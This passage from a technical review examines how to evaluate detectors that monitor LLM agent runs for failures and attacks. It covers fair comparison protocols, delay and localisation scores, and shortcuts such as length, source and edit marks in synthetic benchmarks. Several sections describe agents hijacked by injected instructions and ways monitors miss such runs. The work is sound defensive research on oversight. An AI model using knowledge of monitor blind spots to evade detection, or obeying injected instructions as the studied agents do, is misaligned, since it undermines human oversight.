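The detectors may also have had unequal information. GuardAgent is a monitor that reads text, but according to the paper, all the baselines share the same graph inputs, which are mainly categories such as the action type and the tool. If GuardAgent had little to read, its low recall doesn't show how well text monitors work in normal use. GPT-5.4 caught 87% of ATBench's unsafe runs when it could read them in full, but also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. The paper describes the adjustment for graph size only for the baselines, but SKYNET's structural encoder could work out a run's length because it receives each step's distance from the start and end of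 the run.

The largest gap in the evidence is that every detector in the table except GuardAgent works at the workflow level. F-GAE, TopoGCL and CoLA are graph detectors, and TraceAegis and GUARDIAN analyse whole traces or the interactions between agents. The table therefore supports the view that SKYNET is a good workflow-level detector, but not that workflow-level detection beats step-level detection.

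Zhang and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they removed the structural encoder, which lowered recall from 94.8% to 90.6%. But the main table reports a recall of 89.4% for the complete system on the same data, and this unexplained 5.4-point difference between runs is larger than the 4.2-point drop. The reduced version is also still a workflow-level detector, because its semantic encoder passes information along the graph's arrows. A better test would delete the arrows, score each step by its own attributes, use the highest step score as the run's score, and set the threshold on normal runs as before.

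### A protocol for a fair comparison

All the detectors should read the same runs, and the tester should set every threshold using the same normal runs, which have to come from the agent under test. When Dubey moved a detector from agents based on one language model to agents based on another, the detector flagged 75% of the normal runs, and its AUROC was close to chance at 0.53. After recalibration on the new agents' runs, its AUROC was 0.89. If one detector in a comparison is recalibrated and another isn't, the result mostly measures the effect of recalibration.

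Every detector should also have access to the same information, and any version with more or less information should have a separate entry. Gao applied this rule to monitors that read a language model's internal activations, comparing them with a baseline monitor that could use everything visible in the trace up to the same moment. On AgentDojo, at a threshold meant for 10% false alarms, adding the activations to the visible information didn't change any decisions on the 38 cases with a successful attack. The activations might have looked valuable if the baseline had used only part of the trace. For workflow-level detectors, the corresponding baseline is a step-level detector that can read the earlier steps.

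A fair comparison requires both detectors to decide at the same point in a run. Testers can have both judge the finished run or have both judge after every step, preferably using both approaches. A detector that waits until the end has all the evidence, which gives it an unfair advantage in recall over one that must decide before each payment.

The tester should set the false-alarm budget per run, base thresholds on the highest score in each normal run, and report the false-alarm rate measured on separate normal runs. Simple rules based on run length, token count and error status should go through the same procedure, as should checks written for the task. Dubey wrote one program that recalculates a total from the tool results the agent received, and another that checks that the agent made every required call. On later runs not used to write them, the two together caught 93% of failures with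 no false alarms in 64 normal runs. Such checks compare steps with one another, so a sophisticated workflow-level detector has to beat them too.

The same table should show how much computation each detector uses per run. Dubey's detector needs less than a millisecond per step, including input preparation, so checking a 50-step run takes under 50 milliseconds. SKYNET averages 81 milliseconds for a finished run. A judge that reads a 50-step run once at the end processes 50 steps. If it instead rereads the run so far after each step, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 steps, unless the software can reuse earlier computation. A step-level judge that reads each step by itself avoids most of this computation and may be the better choice even if its recall is somewhat lower.

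The comparison should also include a combined detector, because the two types may catch different runs. Of Dubey's 1,002 injected failures, 273 were caught only by the accumulating detector, 57 only by the memoryless one, 372 by both and 300 by neither. The combined detector has to stay within the same false-alarm budget, since flagging a run whenever either detector does can nearly double the false alarms. It may also perform worse than one of its parts. Dubey's learned combination caught about 600 of these failures, fewer than the accumulating detector's total of 645 (273 + 372), although the combination had the better average AUROC across datasets.

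Finally, the tester should report recall separately for anomalies visible in a single step, such as a payment call with an impossible account number, and those that appear only across steps, such as a payment made without the required approval. *BraveGuard* (2026) notes that whether an action is safe can depend on which files the agent read earlier and what it sends over the network afterwards, which is a further reason to label complete runs. To sort the anomalies, annotators can first see the suspicious step with only the task and the policy, and then the whole trace. Anomalies they recognise only in the whole trace go into the cross-step group.

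Suppose a step-level detector catches 80% of single-step anomalies and 20% of cross-step ones, while a workflow-level detector catches 60% of each. If the two kinds are equally common, the workflow-level detector catches more overall, 60% against 50%. If four in five anomalies are visible in a single step, the step-level detector catches more, 68% against 60%. Reporting the two kinds separately lets a company calculate the overall rates for its own mix of anomalies. It also helps explain why a workflow-level detector does better. If the advantage comes from relating steps to one another, it should appear mainly on cross-step anomalies. An equally large advantage on single-step anomalies would suggest that the detector has a stronger model, more text to read or a looser threshold.

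## Scoring when an alarm comes and where it points

Two detectors can flag the same runs, but one may raise its alarm before the invoice agent pays and the other after. They can also point an engineer to different steps. Recall and precision on whole runs don't capture either difference, so a test needs separate scores for timing and location.

### Delay and deadline

If the onset is at step τ and the first alarm is at step t, the delay is t − τ steps. An alarm before the onset is false even if the run later goes wrong, because the run was still normal at that point.

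Whether an alarm came in time depends on the deadline as well as the delay. The deadline is the last step before an irreversible action. In the invoice workflow, this action is the payment at step 6, so a detector that reads completed steps has to raise its alarm by step 5. Suppose the agent misreads the €4,200 invoice as €42,000 at step 3, and the manager approves the wrong sum without checking it.

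| First alarm | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | – | False alarm |
| Step 3 | 0 | Payment stopped |
| Step 5 | 2 | Payment stopped |
| Step 6 | 3 | Anomaly detected after the payment |
| None | – | Anomaly missed |

Some anomalies leave no time for a warning. With the invented approval, for example, the onset is the payment itself. A tester should therefore report how many anomalous runs have their onset by the deadline and what share of those the detector catches in time.

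The onset depends on what the labels record. In the run with the hidden instruction, an alarm at step 3 is correct if the label marks the attack and premature if the label marks the agent's behaviour.

To check whether a detector's early alarms predict failures, a tester can compare the alarm rate on the steps before the onset with the rate on the same steps of normal runs. If the two rates are equal, the early alarms are false alarms that happened to occur in runs that later failed. Testers can also expect equal rates when they inject faults at random steps, because nothing earlier in the run can predict the injection.

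### Credit for random alarms

If a score rewards early alarms without penalising premature ones, the best strategy is to raise an alarm at step 1 of every run. Random alarms also do well, because a program that flags each step with 10% probability raises its first alarm at about step 10 on average, well before a detector that waits for evidence of an anomaly at step 31. The judges in *PASTABench* stopped nearly half of the runs before the first sign of danger, so they would also benefit from such a score.

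Research on time series, such as measurements of a server's load, often scores detectors with point adjustment, a rule with a similar flaw. Anomalies can last for many time points, and one alarm may be enough to alert an engineer. Under this rule, a detector that flags at least one point of an anomaly gets credit for flagging all of them.

Suppose a tester applies this rule to 50-step runs that are anomalous from step 31 to the end. The random program flags at least one of the 20 anomalous steps with probability

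1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

so 88% of the time it gets credit for all 20. The table shows its scores over many such runs.

| Scoring of steps | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without point adjustment | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| With point adjustment | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The program also flags an average of three normal steps per run, but these hardly affect its precision because nearly 18 anomalous steps per run count as correct detections. The false flags would matter far more in live use, since the program would raise a false alarm before the onset in 96% of the runs.

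### Range-based scores and recall within k steps

Range-based precision and recall give partial credit instead. They treat each anomaly as a range of steps, and each unbroken series of flags as another range. In a simple version, recall for one anomaly is

α × (1 if the detector flags any step in the range, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (weighted share of the range that it flags)

where the tester chooses α between 0 and 1. Precision is the share of each flagged range that lies inside an anomaly, averaged over the flagged ranges.

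With α = 0 and equal weights, a detector that flags only the last two of 20 anomalous steps has a recall of 0.10. The tester can reward early detection by giving the first step a weight of 20, the second 19, and so on down to 1. Flagging the last two steps then gives a recall of 0.01, while flagging the first two gives 0.19. But a large α brings back the flaw of point adjustment. At α = 0.5 with equal weights, the random program still has an average recall of 0.49.

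These scores suit a monitor that keeps flagging steps while the run continues. If the first alarm stops the agent, the detector cannot flag the rest of the range. A better measure then is recall within k steps, the share of anomalous runs in which the first alarm comes at the onset or at most k steps later. For the misread invoice, k would be 2, because the onset is at step 3 and the deadline is at step 5.

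The tester also has to set a fixed limit on the share of normal runs that trigger a false alarm, using thresholds calibrated on whole normal runs. This removes the advantage of random alarms. If the random program is allowed to flag only 5% of normal 50-step runs, it can flag about one step in 1,000, and its chance of hitting a 20-step anomaly falls from 88% to 2%.

Average delay is a poor substitute because it leaves out the runs that a detector misses. Suppose detector A catches 50 of 100 anomalous runs, each with a delay of one step. Detector B catches the same 50 runs with the same delay, and another 30 with a delay of six steps. The average delay is one step for A and 2.9 steps for B, so B looks slower even though it is never later than A on any run.

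One of Dubey's checks compares each tool result with the forms that the tool can return. When it flagged an injected failure, it did so within one step of the onset in 215 of 218 cases. But it caught only 46% of the runs with corrupted context, 44% of those with loops, and none with other types of injected failure.

### Room after the onset

A detector that accumulates evidence needs the run to continue for some time after the onset. On Dubey's 1,002 injected failures, the detector with memory had higher recall than the one without, by 0.09 when at most three steps followed the onset, 0.14 with four to eight, and 0.40 with nine or more. Some of these runs probably come from a simulator that generates the detectors' input directly, so the gap may be different for real agents. But the pattern was similar on the 771 failed and 1,111 normal runs that Dubey used from AFTraj-2K, another project's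 collection. When at least nine steps followed the onset, the detector with memory caught 51% of failures and the one without caught 17%. Neither caught any failures when three or fewer steps followed.

Few of the 771 failures in AFTraj-2K continued for long after the onset. The run ended within three steps in 61% of them, and only 53 had nine steps or more. Across all the failures, the detector with memory had an AUROC of 0.745, but its recall was only 4.8% when false alarms were limited to 5%, about what random alarms would achieve.

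A detector can also look better on one agent than on another because the first agent's runs continue for more steps after the onset. Dubey's detector caught 57% of the failures of an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, but only 38% of those of an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash doing the same long research task. The Qwen runs had a median of eight steps after the onset, and the Gemini runs had four. Among runs with a similar number of steps after the onset, recall was 56% for Qwen and 53% for Gemini. Results should therefore list recall by the number of steps after the onset, or at least give the median number of steps.

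### Prefixes cut by percentage

Some tests measure earliness by cutting finished traces at a percentage of their length. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% for 376 runs on programming tasks and 660 customer-service runs from τ-bench. For the programming runs, their largest set of features separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.81 after the first quarter. As they point out, this is not a live alarm. Ten steps into a live run, there is no way to tell whether a quarter of the run has passed or nearly all of it.

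Cutting each run at a fixed fraction of its length can also reveal the final length, since a quarter of a 40-step run is ten steps and a quarter of an 80-step run is 20. The failed programming runs were generally shorter than the successful ones, so a short prefix was a sign of failure. A model that used only the size of the first quarter reached an AUROC of 0.79, and adding features about the dependencies between steps raised it by 0.005. A live detector would lose much of this advantage, because after ten steps every run has a ten-step prefix.

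Cutting runs at a fixed number of steps or seconds avoids the leak, as long as runs that end before the cut stay in the results. The tester also needs to know the onset. Zhao and colleagues label these runs only as successes or failures, so some of the failed runs may still have been normal after the first quarter. Their "time to detection" is the earliest percentage at which the AUROC reaches 0.70. The AUROC measures how well the detector ranks the prefixes as a group, not when it would raise an alarm in a particular run.

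### Measures of location

The step at which a detector raises an alarm can differ from the step it blames. If it raises the alarm at step 6 and correctly blames step 3, its delay is three steps but its location is exact. Let t* be the labelled step and t̂ the step that the detector names. The main measures are:

- Agent accuracy: the share of runs in which the detector names the responsible agent. An agent usually acts several times, so this can be right when the step is wrong.
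- Exact step accuracy: the share of runs in which t̂ = t*.
- Accuracy within a tolerance of k steps: the share in which |t̂ − t*| ≤ k.
- Top-k accuracy: the share in which t* is among the k steps that the detector ranks as most suspicious.
- Joint exact match: the share in which the step is right and the detector also gets something else right, such as a description of the error.

Two methods can differ widely on one measure and barely on another. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested BM25, a keyword-search formula that ranks steps by the words they share with the task. On the 126 runs from Who&When's automatically generated teams, BM25 ranked the labelled step first in 12.7% of cases and among the first three in 65.9%. On the same runs, Zhao and colleagues measured 45.2% and 66.7% for GPT-5.5. Keyword search is therefore almost as useful as GPT-5.5 to an engineer who will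 read three steps, but much worse for software that automatically returns the agent to the state before the error.

### Random and fixed-position baselines

In a run of n steps, a random guess names the right step with probability 1/n, and three different guesses include it with probability 3/n. The baseline for a dataset is the average of these probabilities over its runs. For one run of five steps and one of 50, random guessing gives an exact-step accuracy of 11%, whereas using the average length of 27.5 steps would give 3.6%.

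Published baselines for the same data can disagree. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced Who&When, report 19.1% for random guessing on runs from the automatically generated teams, while Zhao and colleagues measured 11.9%. These runs average 8.7 steps and have at most ten, so uniform guessing should score close to the lower figure.

A tolerance makes guessing much easier. Who&When's other 58 runs come from a hand-built system and have 5 to 130 steps. With a tolerance of five steps either way, GPT-4o found the error in 43.1% of them when it read the whole trace at once, and in 33.6% when it read one step at a time. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) lists how many of these runs fall into each of six length groups. Using the midpoint of each group, and assuming that errors are spread evenly over the runs, random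 guessing would be right about 34% of the time, so reading one step at a time did no better than chance. The tolerance also changes which method scores higher, because reading one step at a time found the exact step more often (7.9% compared with 4.4%).

Errors are usually spread unevenly, so a program that always names the same position can beat a random guess. The table gives exact step accuracy from Duan and colleagues' tests. RecordRoute, their own method, learns from labelled failures to rank steps by their words and characters. The figures for Who&When Pro, whose failures are injected, are averages over eight agent frameworks.

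| Method | Who&When Pro | TraceElephant | Who&When, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 31.1% | 8.7% | 11.9% |
| First step | 34.8% | 5.5% | 15.9% |
| Middle step | 25.0% | 8.7% | 7.9% |
| Last step | 29.1% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| RecordRoute | 88.5% | 27.1% | 37.5% |

RecordRoute does far better here than naming the same position every time, but it had trained on runs from the same dataset. When Duan and colleagues tested it on agent frameworks absent from its Who&When Pro training data, it located 49.0% of the errors, with all runs weighted equally, while always naming the last step located 49.4%. Without that baseline, 49% would look like a good result on unfamiliar frameworks.

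Scoring rules can favour a position too. In 20 of the 126 runs from the generated teams, the labelled step is the first. Zhao and colleagues resolve ties in favour of the earlier step, so a judge that returns no answer can still get credit for these runs.

Agent accuracy should be compared with a baseline that always names the same agent. For the hand-built system, Zhang and colleagues report 12% accuracy for random guessing. But the system has only five agents, so always naming the one that makes the most decisive errors, a web browser agent, would be correct at least 20% of the time.

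### Scores on Who&When since 2025

The first results on Who&When, in 2025, were an agent accuracy of 53.5% and an exact step accuracy of 14.2%, which Zhang and colleagues got with two different methods. Showing GPT-4o the whole trace gave the first figure, but a step accuracy of only 8.7%. Showing it one step at a time until it reported an error gave the second, but an agent accuracy of 32.1%. All four figures are averages over the two parts of the dataset and over runs with and without the correct answer to the task. Including the answer helped considerably. For example, the step-by-step method found 25.5% of the errors on the generated teams with the answer and 15.3% without it.

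Models have improved a great deal since then. The table shows exact step accuracy, with 2026 results from three groups of researchers.

| Method | Tested by | Generated teams | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step, without the answer (2025) | Zhang and colleagues | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Zhao and colleagues | 45.2% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | Zhao and colleagues | 45.2% | not tested |
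| GPT-6 Astra | Zhao and colleagues | 47.6–50.0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Zheng and colleagues | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Zheng and colleagues | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% |

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) appears to base its results on 63 runs of the generated teams and 28 of the hand-built system, so one run in the smaller group changes the accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, traces how an error spreads through a run and then checks whether correcting a suspected step would have prevented the failure. It reaches 50% with the old GPT-4o, so the procedure around a model can matter as much as the model.

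We can't tell from the table which of the 2026 methods is best. GPT-5.5's 95% interval runs from 36.5% to 54.0%, which includes every other 2026 result for the generated teams. Zhao and colleagues also tested some models twice. Claude Opus 5 scored 45.2% both times but named a different step the second time in nine of the 126 runs, and GPT-6 Astra named a different step in six.

These figures may understate the models' ability. Zhao and colleagues showed the judges at most 1,500 characters of each step, which shortened at least one step in 108 of the 126 runs. Experts also often blame different steps in the same failed run, so some of the models' apparent mistakes are probably defensible answers.

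Agent accuracy remains much higher than step accuracy, especially in long runs. On the hand-built system, Zheng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of runs and the right step in 35.7%. Agent accuracy is useful for deciding which agent's instructions to revise, but it doesn't measure whether the model can find the error in a particular run.

### Right step, wrong reason

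A detector can name the right step without finding the error. In preliminary tests for TrajAD, Liu and colleagues found that models scored about 71.5% on naming the correct step. But when they read the outputs, they saw that the models had often guessed the number without identifying what was wrong. Guessing was probably easier than it would be with natural failures, because the edits in TrajBench were placed preferentially in the middle of a run.

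Liu and colleagues therefore adopted a joint exact match that also compares the detector's description of the error with a reference text. Their similarity must exceed 0.2. It is calculated as twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both texts. On this score, TrajAD reached 53.8%, while four models without the special training scored 3.3% to 9.1%. Liu and colleagues don't say which models had reached 71.5%, so we can't tell from the difference between the two scores how many correct step numbers were guesses.

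The stricter score compares spelling instead of meaning, so it can reject a correct description. If the reference is "paid €42,000 instead of €4,200" and a model correctly writes "wrong amount", the similarity is well below 0.2. Unlike the other models, TrajAD learned the style of the reference texts in training, so part of its lead may come from wording. People could check this by judging a sample of the descriptions that failed the comparison.

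There is a similar gap on Who&When Pro, where Duan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B without training it on the dataset. The model named the right step in 62.3% of runs, but got the agent, step and error type all right in only 15.9%. The prompt listed the error types, but the model may have interpreted them differently from how they were used in the labels.

When Liu and colleagues left the embodied tasks out of TrajAD's training, its ability to locate anomalies in those tasks also suffered more than its ability to detect them. Detection barely declined, but the joint exact match was 38.3%, compared with 52.5% for the version trained on all domains. The untrained model scored 11.5%.

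How much it helps for an alarm to give the correct reason depends on what happens after the alarm. Dubey took 55 runs with wrong answers, returned each to an earlier checkpoint and let the agent continue. The agent recovered in 16% of runs with no further information, in 36% when told to check its work, and in 45% when told which check had failed. Naming the failed check added only about five recoveries, so most of the measured benefit came from telling the agent to check its work.

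## Shortcuts that synthetic failures leave behind

On some datasets, a rule that always picks the same step locates errors about as well as a trained detector. A simple rule can also score well at judging whole runs. Suppose a company takes its normal invoice runs from last year's archive and produces the faulty ones this month. A program that reads only the date separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but it would be useless on new runs. The date is a shortcut, a feature that separates the classes in a dataset only because of how someone built it.

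Zhao and colleagues found several shortcuts in the data for their own benchmark, CatchBench. It tests detectors on the agent's configuration before a run, on a growing prefix of the trace, and on the finished trace. It contains 1,187 configurations and 1,162 runs, and it scores 72 methods, from simple rules to language models. Each record is tagged with the process that produced its label, so testers can examine each source separately.

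### Order

In the configuration test, the detector reads an agent's task and its list of tools, and flags the tools that the task doesn't require. An invoice agent, for instance, needs to look up suppliers but not to delete them. One of the six sources consists of 340 tool lists made from the attack cases in InjecAgent. Each list combines the one tool that the user needs with the tools that an attacker wants the agent to use.

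The program that wrote the InjecAgent lists always put the user's tool first. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest, without reading the names, finds all 510 unnecessary tools with no false alarms, for an F1 of 1.00. The rule isn't perfect on any other source, and it scores only 0.45 and 0.11 on two sources taken from public projects. An average over all six sources would have hidden the problem. Shuffling each list would remove this shortcut, and the rule would then score roughly 0.6 on the InjecAgent lists, less than the 0.75 from flagging every tool.

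A language model scored 0.99 on the same lists. It may have used the order, or it may have noticed that the attacker's tools had nothing to do with the user's request. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) distinguishes between a cue being present in synthetic training data and a model relying on it. A classifier found a real signal of whether items were authentic, but a further test found no measurable difference in how much models relied on it. The paper recommends following such a finding with an intervention. Here, that would mean rerunning the language model on shuffled lists, and if it still scores 0.99, it wasn't using the order.

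Labels can also create an order shortcut. Naagarajan and Streif labelled the decisive step in failed customer-service runs by replaying the agent's actions to find the one that put the goal out of reach. In most of these failures, no such action exists because the agent gives up. By convention, they then labelled the step where the agent handed the customer to a human, or its last tool call. Because of this convention, always picking the last step is right for 67% to 96% of the failures, depending on the subset. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on failures of that kind, picking the last step does little better than chance.

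### Length

A long run can be a legitimate warning sign, since a stuck agent may keep trying, but failed runs are longer in some datasets and shorter in others. In the desktop tasks used to test CURA, failed runs were more than twice as long as successful ones, while in CatchBench's programming runs from SWE-Gym, failed runs were shorter. Naagarajan and Streif found a difference even within τ-bench. Ranking runs by transcript length, longest first, separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.74 for the airline tasks but 0.46 for the shop tasks. A detector that learned from the airline runs to flag long transcripts would therefore do slightly worse than chance on the shop runs.

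Fault injection adds length differences of its own. A planted loop makes a run longer, and a disabled tool may end it early.

Testers usually check whether a detector has learned more than run length by comparing it with a model that uses only length. The result can depend on what relationship between length and failure that model can fit. Zhao and colleagues tested features that describe how the steps of a run depend on one another. Their linear control assumed that each additional step changes the log-odds of failure by the same amount. It reached an AUROC of 0.66 on the SWE-Gym runs, and adding the dependency features raised this to 0.80. When they replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve, length alone reached 0.82, and adding the dependency features didn't improve it.

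| Runs | Gain in AUROC over a linear size control | Gain over a flexible size control |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (376) | +0.147 (0.080 to 0.214) | −0.005 (−0.026 to 0.015) |
| τ-bench (660) | +0.046 (−0.005 to 0.098) | +0.045 (0.008 to 0.083) |
| OpenHands (600) | −0.001 (−0.010 to 0.008) | +0.006 (−0.007 to 0.018) |
| ScienceWorld (128) | +0.068 (0.017 to 0.129) | +0.055 (0.001 to 0.115) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. On SWE-Gym, the relation between size and failure evidently isn't linear. The dependency features are partly related to size, so they could pick up the part of that relation that a linear fit misses. The gain on τ-bench is smaller, but it is better evidence that dependencies matter because it hardly changes with the size control.

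The SWE-Gym result is tentative, though. A control based on decision trees left a gain of 0.039, and Zhao and colleagues treat all these comparisons as exploratory because they added the flexible controls after seeing the linear results.

A stricter control compares only runs of the same size. Zhao and colleagues did this for GAAN, a graph-based detector with an average AUROC of 0.77 on SWE-Gym. Its scores rose as runs got shorter, with a rank correlation of −0.74. Among pairs of equal size, its average AUROC was 0.65. Only 224 of the 376 runs had a partner of the same size with the opposite outcome, so the lower figure comes from a different set of runs as well as a stricter test.

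Naagarajan and Streif instead subtracted the part of each detector's score that transcript length could predict. This lowered the AUROC of their detector, which reads the agent's internal activations, from 0.79 to 0.68. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of length, so the remaining signal could still include some effect of length, as in the SWE-Gym comparison.

### Source

All the normal runs used to train and test SKYNET, the workflow-level detector, come from ETO, which has agents working in a simulated household, science lab and online shop. All 808 anomalous runs come from three other collections (Agent-SafetyBench, AgentErrorBench and ATBench). A detector could therefore get a perfect score just by recognising runs from ETO and flagging everything else.

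Zhang and colleagues used anomalous runs from three independent groups to avoid a bias from designing the training and test data together, and they removed raw text and size cues from the graph-based baselines. But the inputs still include tool names, which can identify a collection, as can small differences in how a program converts each collection's records into graphs. Drawing the anomalies from several collections doesn't solve this problem if the normal runs all come from another one.

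Simpler detectors do suspiciously well on Agent-SafetyBench and AgentErrorBench, where GUARDIAN missed nothing and F-GAE and TraceAegis missed little. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to coarse shifts in the trace or in coordination, which graph detectors find easily. Those shifts could come from the failures or equally from differences in agents, tools and recording formats.

The types of failure in AgentErrorBench make it more plausible that the source of the runs affected the results. F-GAE caught 197 of the benchmark's 200 runs without using any raw text, so it caught at least 15 of the 18 runs labelled as hallucinations or misattributed causes, where the mistake is in what the agent wrote or thought. These mistakes may also have changed the later steps, for example by sending the agent into a loop.

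SKYNET's recall on ATBench, however, varied with the type of fault. That variation would be hard to explain if SKYNET only recognised which collection the data came from. It probably responds to both source and behaviour, but the published results can't show how much each contributes.

Testing SKYNET on normal runs from the anomalous collections could show whether it detects anomalies or only recognizes which collection a run came from. The published test includes no such runs, although ATBench has 503 safe ones. SKYNET flags 82.7% of ATBench's unsafe runs. If it flagged the same share of the safe runs, about 416, its recall on ATBench would not be evidence that it can detect anomalies. If it flagged only four or five, as its false-positive rate on ETO would predict, the source of the runs would explain very little of that recall. A result in between would call for a second test, in which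 SKYNET also trains on some of the safe ATBench runs, to show whether it can tell safe from unsafe once it has seen normal runs from that collection.

In some of ATBench's safe runs, the agent resisted an attack, and a company might want an alarm for those. A tester should therefore read the flagged safe runs before counting them all as errors.

### One generator is not enough

Producing both classes with the same generator removes the most obvious differences in source. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) uses one language model to write 12,536 runs with the same sets of tools. In 5,536 of them, the agent follows an injected instruction. The rest are 4,000 ordinary runs, 1,500 in which the agent resists the injection, and 1,500 hard negatives, whose legitimate content resembles an attack.

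A simple classifier using only surface features caught 55.4% of the attacks. It caught 88% of those where the agent works for the attacker until the end of the run, but only 8% of those where the agent returns to the user's task after one or two hostile steps. The overall recall of a more complex detector therefore depends heavily on easy cases, and its results on the brief hijacks are much more informative.

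A less visible shortcut remained in the data. Each run takes place in an invented world with its own user, organisation and contacts, and runs from the same world tend to belong to the same class. *AgentDrift* measures this shortcut. *DriftNet* (2026), which introduces a detector trained on the dataset, repeats the measurement on a split that keeps each task entirely in the training or the test set. A program that only looked up the world and predicted its most common training label was right in 86.9% of cases, compared with 55.0% for always predicting the larger class. Separating the tasks didn't remove the shortcut, because the same worlds still appeared in both sets. The DriftNet detector reads text that includes names, companies and addresses, so its results may partly reflect this shortcut, as the paper acknowledges.

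A generator can also leave artifacts in text that the agent didn't write. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. With GPT-4o in that role, a detector that measures how far a transcript's text is from that of successful runs had an AUROC of 0.81. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with an open model, the text detector's AUROC fell to 0.55, close to chance, while that of their activation-based detector rose from 0.78 to 0.81. The text detector had apparently relied on a feature of GPT-4o's customer messages that no real customer would reproduce.

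### Edit marks

When a tester plants a fault by editing a record, the edit may break a rule that every clean record follows. A detector can then learn the rule and find the fault without relying on what makes it harmful.

Zhao and colleagues encountered this in CatchBench-Gold, for which they planted faults in 188 successful SWE-Gym runs. They represented each run as a graph that links a step on a file to an earlier step on the same file. In 82 runs, they redirected one link to an older step, as if the agent had relied on an outdated version of the file. In the other 106, they deleted a link, as if the agent had acted without the information it needed.

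The program that built the clean graphs always linked each step on a file to the previous step on that file. Both edits break this pattern. Zhao and colleagues wrote a check that looks only for such breaks. It ranked the planted fault first in all 188 runs and flagged none of the 188 originals, and this result held across five random placements of the faults. A more general measure, the distance between linked steps, detected 70% of the outdated links and fewer than 1% of the deleted ones.

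They had already controlled for a different clue. The injector can plant an outdated link only where a step already has a link, so choosing steps with links found 17% of these faults, compared with 3% for random guessing. When they ranked only the steps that the injector could have chosen, the clue disappeared, and both methods found 35%. This control accounted only for where the edit went, so it did not affect the broken pattern in the edit itself.

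Other datasets may contain similar marks. AgentChaosBench gives each repeated call in a planted loop its own reserved arguments. If those arguments occur nowhere else, a program can find every loop by searching for them. Its planted delays all last about 15 seconds, so a detector trained on them could learn that duration instead of what an unusual delay looks like. In TrajBench, a language model writes the steps after each edit, while the steps in the normal traces come from the original agent. A mid-run change in writing style is therefore a sign of an anomaly in TrajBench but not in a company's logs.

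### CatchBench's test for injected faults

Zhao and colleagues set five conditions that an injected dataset must meet before its scores count as evidence about detectors:

1. The fault corresponds to a documented way in which agents fail.
2. No simple program can find the fault just from how the dataset was built.
3. Faulty and clean runs are otherwise similar, for example in length and number of links.
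4. The labels don't depend on any detector.
5. People have confirmed that the edited steps are real faults, in data that records dependencies directly instead of inferring them.

They applied the conditions to the file-based dataset and to a second dataset designed to avoid the broken pattern. To build the second dataset, they changed a value, such as an identifier, in a tool call from a τ-bench run, then rebuilt all the links from the edited record. The replacement is a real value from the same field in another run and looks similar to the original.

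| Condition | File-based dataset | Value-based dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Documented failure | Met | Undetermined |
| No trivial detector | Failed | Undetermined |
| Similar runs | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Independent labels | Met | Met |
| Human validation | Not met | Not met |

Neither dataset passed. Zhao and colleagues still publish scores on them to show how particular detectors respond to particular edits, but they don't use the scores to rank the detectors.

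The value-based dataset came closer to avoiding shortcuts than the table suggests. Six simple programs searched for the edited value using traces of the editing, such as unusual formats or favoured positions. None beat chance by more than 3.4 percentage points, which is within the five-point margin that Zhao and colleagues allowed. A program that checked whether values had appeared earlier in the run found the edited one every time, so the faults were detectable.

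The condition remained undetermined because a check that finds no marks is informative only if it would have detected any that were there. Zhao and colleagues planted obvious marks to test three of the six programs, and all three detected them at rates 38 to 53 percentage points above chance. The other three, including the one with the 3.4-point excess, haven't been tested this way.

The injector also had few opportunities to plant an outdated value, because it needs a run in which a value changes and the agent then uses the new one. It found only 16 such places, in 6 of the 660 τ-bench runs. By contrast, it found 2,077 places, in 614 runs, where it could replace a value with an unrelated one.

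The fifth condition takes the most work. The other four can't replace it, because an edit may leave no mark and also do no harm, and a detector is then right to ignore it.

### Checks for builders

Most of these problems are easy to check for before anyone trains a detector. A natural place to start is with construction-only baselines, programs that use information about how the dataset was built but don't read what the agent did. For the invoice runs, they could use the date, the number of steps, the position of the edited step, the order of the tools or the format of the account number. The builder should score them separately for each source and fault type, since an average can hide a perfect score on one of them. For localisation, Naagarajan and Streif choose the best fixed position on half of the runs, measure its accuracy on the other half, and report how much accuracy a detector adds.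 Choosing the position and measuring it on the same runs would overstate the baseline's accuracy.

If the runs come from several collections or generators, the dataset builder can test whether the inputs reveal a run's source. The test is to train a classifier to predict the source from normal runs only, and it should get the same inputs as the detectors. If the classifier succeeds, a detector could use the source to predict the label whenever the two are correlated. The best remedy is to include normal and anomalous runs from every source, with a similar ratio between them in each. Removing the features that reveal the source is less reliable because others may remain.

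Edits need their own control, which is a harmless edit made to normal runs with the same tools. In the invoice workflow, a harmful edit changes the account number in the payment from 4417 to 7750 but not in the supplier's record. A harmless edit changes the number to 7750 everywhere, so the run contains an edited number but the payment still goes to the account on record. For traces that a language model completes, the same model should also rewrite the ending of some normal runs without introducing an error.

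Suppose a detector flags 85% of the harmful edits, 60% of the harmless edits, and 3% of the untouched normal runs. It is mostly detecting that someone edited the run, which would be easy to miss without the harmless edits because the other two rates look excellent. The false-positive rate on harmless edits should be close to the rate on untouched runs. A higher rate shows that the detector responds to the editing itself, even if the builder can't find the trace that editing left.

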